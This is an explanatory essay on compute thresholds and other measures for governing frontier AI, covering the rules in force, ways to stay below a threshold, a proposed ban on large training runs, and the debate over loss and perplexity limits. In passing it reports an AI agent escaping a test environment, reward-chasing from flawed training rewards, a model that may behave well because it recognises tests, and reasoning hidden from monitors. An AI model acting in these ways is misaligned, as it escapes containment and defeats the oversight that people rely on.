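Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI have mostly used training compute to decide which models their rules cover. They do this because outsiders can rarely tell how a closed model reasons, but a company can't easily hide that it is training a very large one. The training occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks and uses as much electricity as a town.

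*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large training runs draw enough power for others to detect them, governments can block the sale of chips, and laws can specify an amount of compute in FLOP. The chips also come from very few factories, which depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and manufacturing equipment. Developers can also calculate how much compute a run will use before it begins, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities.

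### What crossing a threshold triggers

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the federal government about the training run and its safety tests |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | Publish safety information about each new model; report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

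The European rule is a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The European Commission can also impose the same duties on a smaller model that it considers risky. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that break the rules.

The American order also covered cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. Ansari thinks this showed such reporting is practical, though nobody tested whether the reports would be complete if a customer tried to hide something. Neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical check on the compute figures that developers report.

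### How a fixed threshold erodes

If software becomes *g* times as efficient each year, then

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed now ÷ *g*ᵗ

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If software progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, which is near the bottom of the estimates, the capability will take 10²⁴ FLOP after log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years. If the factor is 10, it will reach that level in 2 years.

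By then the capability is well below the American threshold, and many more people can afford it. A hundred H100s at full rated speed would need 32 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP but less than four months to perform 10²⁴. A government that wanted to keep regulating the capability would have to lower its threshold and start watching much smaller groups of chips. (The slower rate may be closer to the truth for small developers, because some efficiency gains appear only in large runs.)

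A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as training runs grow. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold for large American developers to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Both requests make sense, because any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated as more models cross it each year and the models just below it become more capable.

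### Ways to stay below a threshold

A developer can improve a model's performance without waiting for better algorithms by using more compute for inference, which a training threshold doesn't count. On some tests, reasoning improved the first reasoning models' performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Where this holds, a reasoning model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can match a non-reasoning model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

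A developer can also distil a stronger model. DeepSeek used about 1/9,000 of the European compute threshold to distil R1 into a student model with 32 billion weights, on top of the compute Alibaba had already used for the underlying model.

A developer can also give a finished model more training, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1. SB 53 closes part of this gap by counting later training toward a model's total compute. But R1, one of the most consequential models of 2025, used only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which is below every threshold in the table.

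The last route is to spread one large training run over several small sites. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and after every step the sites average their corrections to keep the copies identical. With 30 billion weights at two bytes each, a site has to send 60 gigabytes per step. Newer methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, let the sites take many steps between exchanges, so ordinary long-distance connections may be enough.

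*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, the site would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten such sites could do it in two months if they lost no time exchanging data.

Scher and Thiergart think one promising defence is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data freely but allow only a slow link to the outside. A link of one megabyte a second could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, but a 60-gigabyte training update would take nearly 17 hours. Even if sites exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, at ten seconds a step, they would compute for 83 minutes and then wait nearly 17 hours for the update. The defence only works at sites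 that inspectors know about and can visit.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made the best-known criticism of these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models also keep overtaking much larger ones. For example, Falcon 180B, released in 2023, lost its lead within a year to much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. The Llama model took about a fifth as much compute to train, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per token. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and measuring risk by combining compute with other evidence.

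Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is a crude measure of danger, but thought it useful for choosing which models to examine further. Regulators can then test those models and decide what precautions each one needs. On this view, a threshold that catches some safe models does little harm, because it only leads to some unnecessary testing.

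A threshold does much more harm when it misses dangerous models, and the defence of thresholds has become weaker on this point. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. 机器之心 also reports that his colleague Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on how fast it did research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

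OpenAI's models had already stopped ranking in order of size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less compute in its main training phase than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern.

A compute threshold fails if it misses some of the most capable models. Lowering it to 10²⁵ FLOP would help for a while. There are also so few companies at the frontier that a government could regulate them by name or by research spending. The threshold would then matter mainly for finding developers nobody had thought to watch, but these are also the developers most likely to train efficiently on few chips.

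### A ban on large training runs

Some researchers want a threshold to mark where training becomes illegal, so that governments could halt AI development if they decided it had become too dangerous. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, asks in *The Closing Window* whether they will still be able to. The arrangement he considers has these parts:

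- States ban training runs above an agreed amount of compute.
- They move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory.
- Devices on the chips, or inspectors, check that nobody is using them for banned training.
- States restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, such as work on general AI capabilities or on training across many sites.
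- Other countries can verify all of this.

People could keep using existing models, which would make the ban much less costly. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make the ban difficult or impossible, and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and greater use of inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can run and copy itself without people |
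| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training across many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to allow verification; weak enforcement |

A government can search for hidden chips or return to negotiations, but it can't remove a method from public knowledge once it has been published. If efficiency improved until one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI, chip controls would fail altogether.

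Existing models are also hard to get rid of. Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Governments have to watch the large clusters to stop people from training a dangerous model, but once the model exists, stopping people from using it would mean watching every cluster big enough to run it. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that could be a cluster of as few as 18 H100s.

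A country also could not easily prove that it had deleted such a model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training leaves many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save it at regular intervals. A model that could do AI research would be especially hard to contain, since people could use it to find more efficient methods without training anything large.

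Barnett accepts that future designs might make the difference between training and inference less clear. If a model became dangerous only after enormous amounts of computation on each problem, governments could still control it through large data centres. His argument is strongest for models like today's, which are already useful on a few chips.

### The cost of restricting research

*The Closing Window* concludes that a ban lasting more than a few months would probably need to restrict research as well. Barnett's earlier study supports this. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations he examined on eight or fewer H100s, which is too few for any plausible limit on chips to have stopped them.

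Governments would therefore have to supervise people, perhaps by keeping track of leading AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and states might refuse to let inspectors see classified projects. Interviews would also achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

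The restrictions would also prevent useful research. Methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train, such as DeepSeek's 8-bit training, often make harmless models cheaper as well. Barnett hopes to restrict only research that increases general capabilities, but he doesn't settle which research that includes or estimate what would be lost by restricting it. He describes the steps he recommends now as relatively cheap. They include tracking chips, selling small customers remote access instead of hardware, and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents. Limiting what scientists may investigate would demand far more, and many democracies would probably refuse without clear evidence of danger.

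Technical verification may also arrive late. Ansari reports an estimate that building reliable compute meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If progress cut compute requirements by a factor of only three each year, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 2.4 × 10²³ after five and a half years and 1.5 × 10²² after eight. Programs can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but researchers measured this when nobody was trying to evade detection.

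Scher and Thiergart think physical access can make up for much of the missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips, check a log of what each one did, and rerun some of the recorded work to see whether it matched. A country would pass if it had too few unexplained chip-hours for a banned training run. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But chip inspectors would face a problem that missile inspectors didn't, because the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model falls every year.

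### Limiting research compute

A threshold for single training runs doesn't cover the experiments that precede them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's chips that goes into making AI more capable. The company would log all its computing work and sort it into categories, such as serving customers, safety monitoring and capability research. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

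In one example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute without a limit and 20% with one. With the limit, customers get 51%. The definition of capability research deliberately includes any project that makes AI more capable, even if the project also makes AI safer.

The models of AI research from earlier in the dispute give a rough idea of the effect. If human researchers keep working as before and software progress is proportional to compute^0.45, as Tadepalli assumes, then progress falls to

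(20 ÷ 66)^0.45 ≈ 58% of its old pace

But automated researchers run on the same chips, so the limit would cover them too. If AI did all the research, both labour and experiment compute would fall to 30% of their old level, and in Tadepalli's model the pace of research would fall to 30% as well. The limit would therefore work best in a software intelligence explosion, the situation people fear most.

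The slowdown would also be temporary. A company whose total compute grew fourfold a year would be doing as much capability research as before the limit within about ten months, even if it never used more than 20% of its compute for that research. To keep progress slow, the permitted share would have to keep shrinking.

The harder problem is that a company could cheat, by renting chips that don't appear in its log or describing capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, it would be nearly a third of the permitted 20%. They suggest putting the figures in the safety plans that SB 53 already requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

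IFP, an American think tank, has a milder version that would begin only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold set in advance. Governments would then encourage companies to move compute and staff into safety research, new applications or serving customers. Waiting avoids moving these resources needlessly if automation turns out to be harmless, but it relies on somebody recognising the danger in time.

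### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI would rather limit a result of training than the compute that goes into it. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. It records how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and people usually give it as a logarithm:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave the correct token)

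This is the same quantity as the loss in the LSTM experiments, and lower is better. On code from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761. In natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typically giving the correct token a probability of about 40% and 47%, respectively.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as the basis for a threshold, because it improves whether a developer uses more chips, better data or a better algorithm. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it for this reason. But measuring perplexity requires access to the model, while an inspector can count chips from outside the company.

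Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as finding a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. He expects new and transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says he doesn't know what those abilities will be.

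There may be little time to agree on limits. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. An unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. The trend is based on few models, and Mowshowitz reports a suspicion, which he doubts, that the acceleration is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

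On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could loosen these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind, and said OpenAI had lost ground when it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

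Companies also can't directly compare their scores. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 16, so the word's total loss is 2.77. If one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, their losses per token are 2.77 and 1.39, although they predicted the word equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. The companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

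### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss figures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool and agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but he sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after the main training phase. The table shows OpenAI's loss figures alongside scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, as 机器之心 reports them.

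| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. These results are strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but a weaker objection to Pachocki's proposal, which combined perplexity with other measurements.

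Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Changing how a training run ends, or giving the model an additional goal, can raise the loss without harming the finished product. Customers pay for capability rather than low loss, so a company that made its model do worse on capability tests would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

He also worries that a limit on loss would push companies toward smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave, and Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks, any of which might have such a flaw. Among four recent Claude models that went through the same later training, the larger ones behaved better in an automated audit, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for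 the largest.

Four models from one company are a small sample, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Larger models can also do more without writing down their reasoning, which worries OpenAI. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve at the same rate. That may be true of monitors that watch a model's actions, but even a better monitor can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

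Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access to unreleased models. Anthropic also said on 30 November that it would delay the main training phase of its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

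Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days between training a new internal model and using it for AI research. Anthropic's unreleased models date from August, September and November, so a ten-day wait would take up between a sixth and a third of the time between models. The company could keep using its previous model in the meantime, so the wait would give evaluators time to test the new one without slowing research much.
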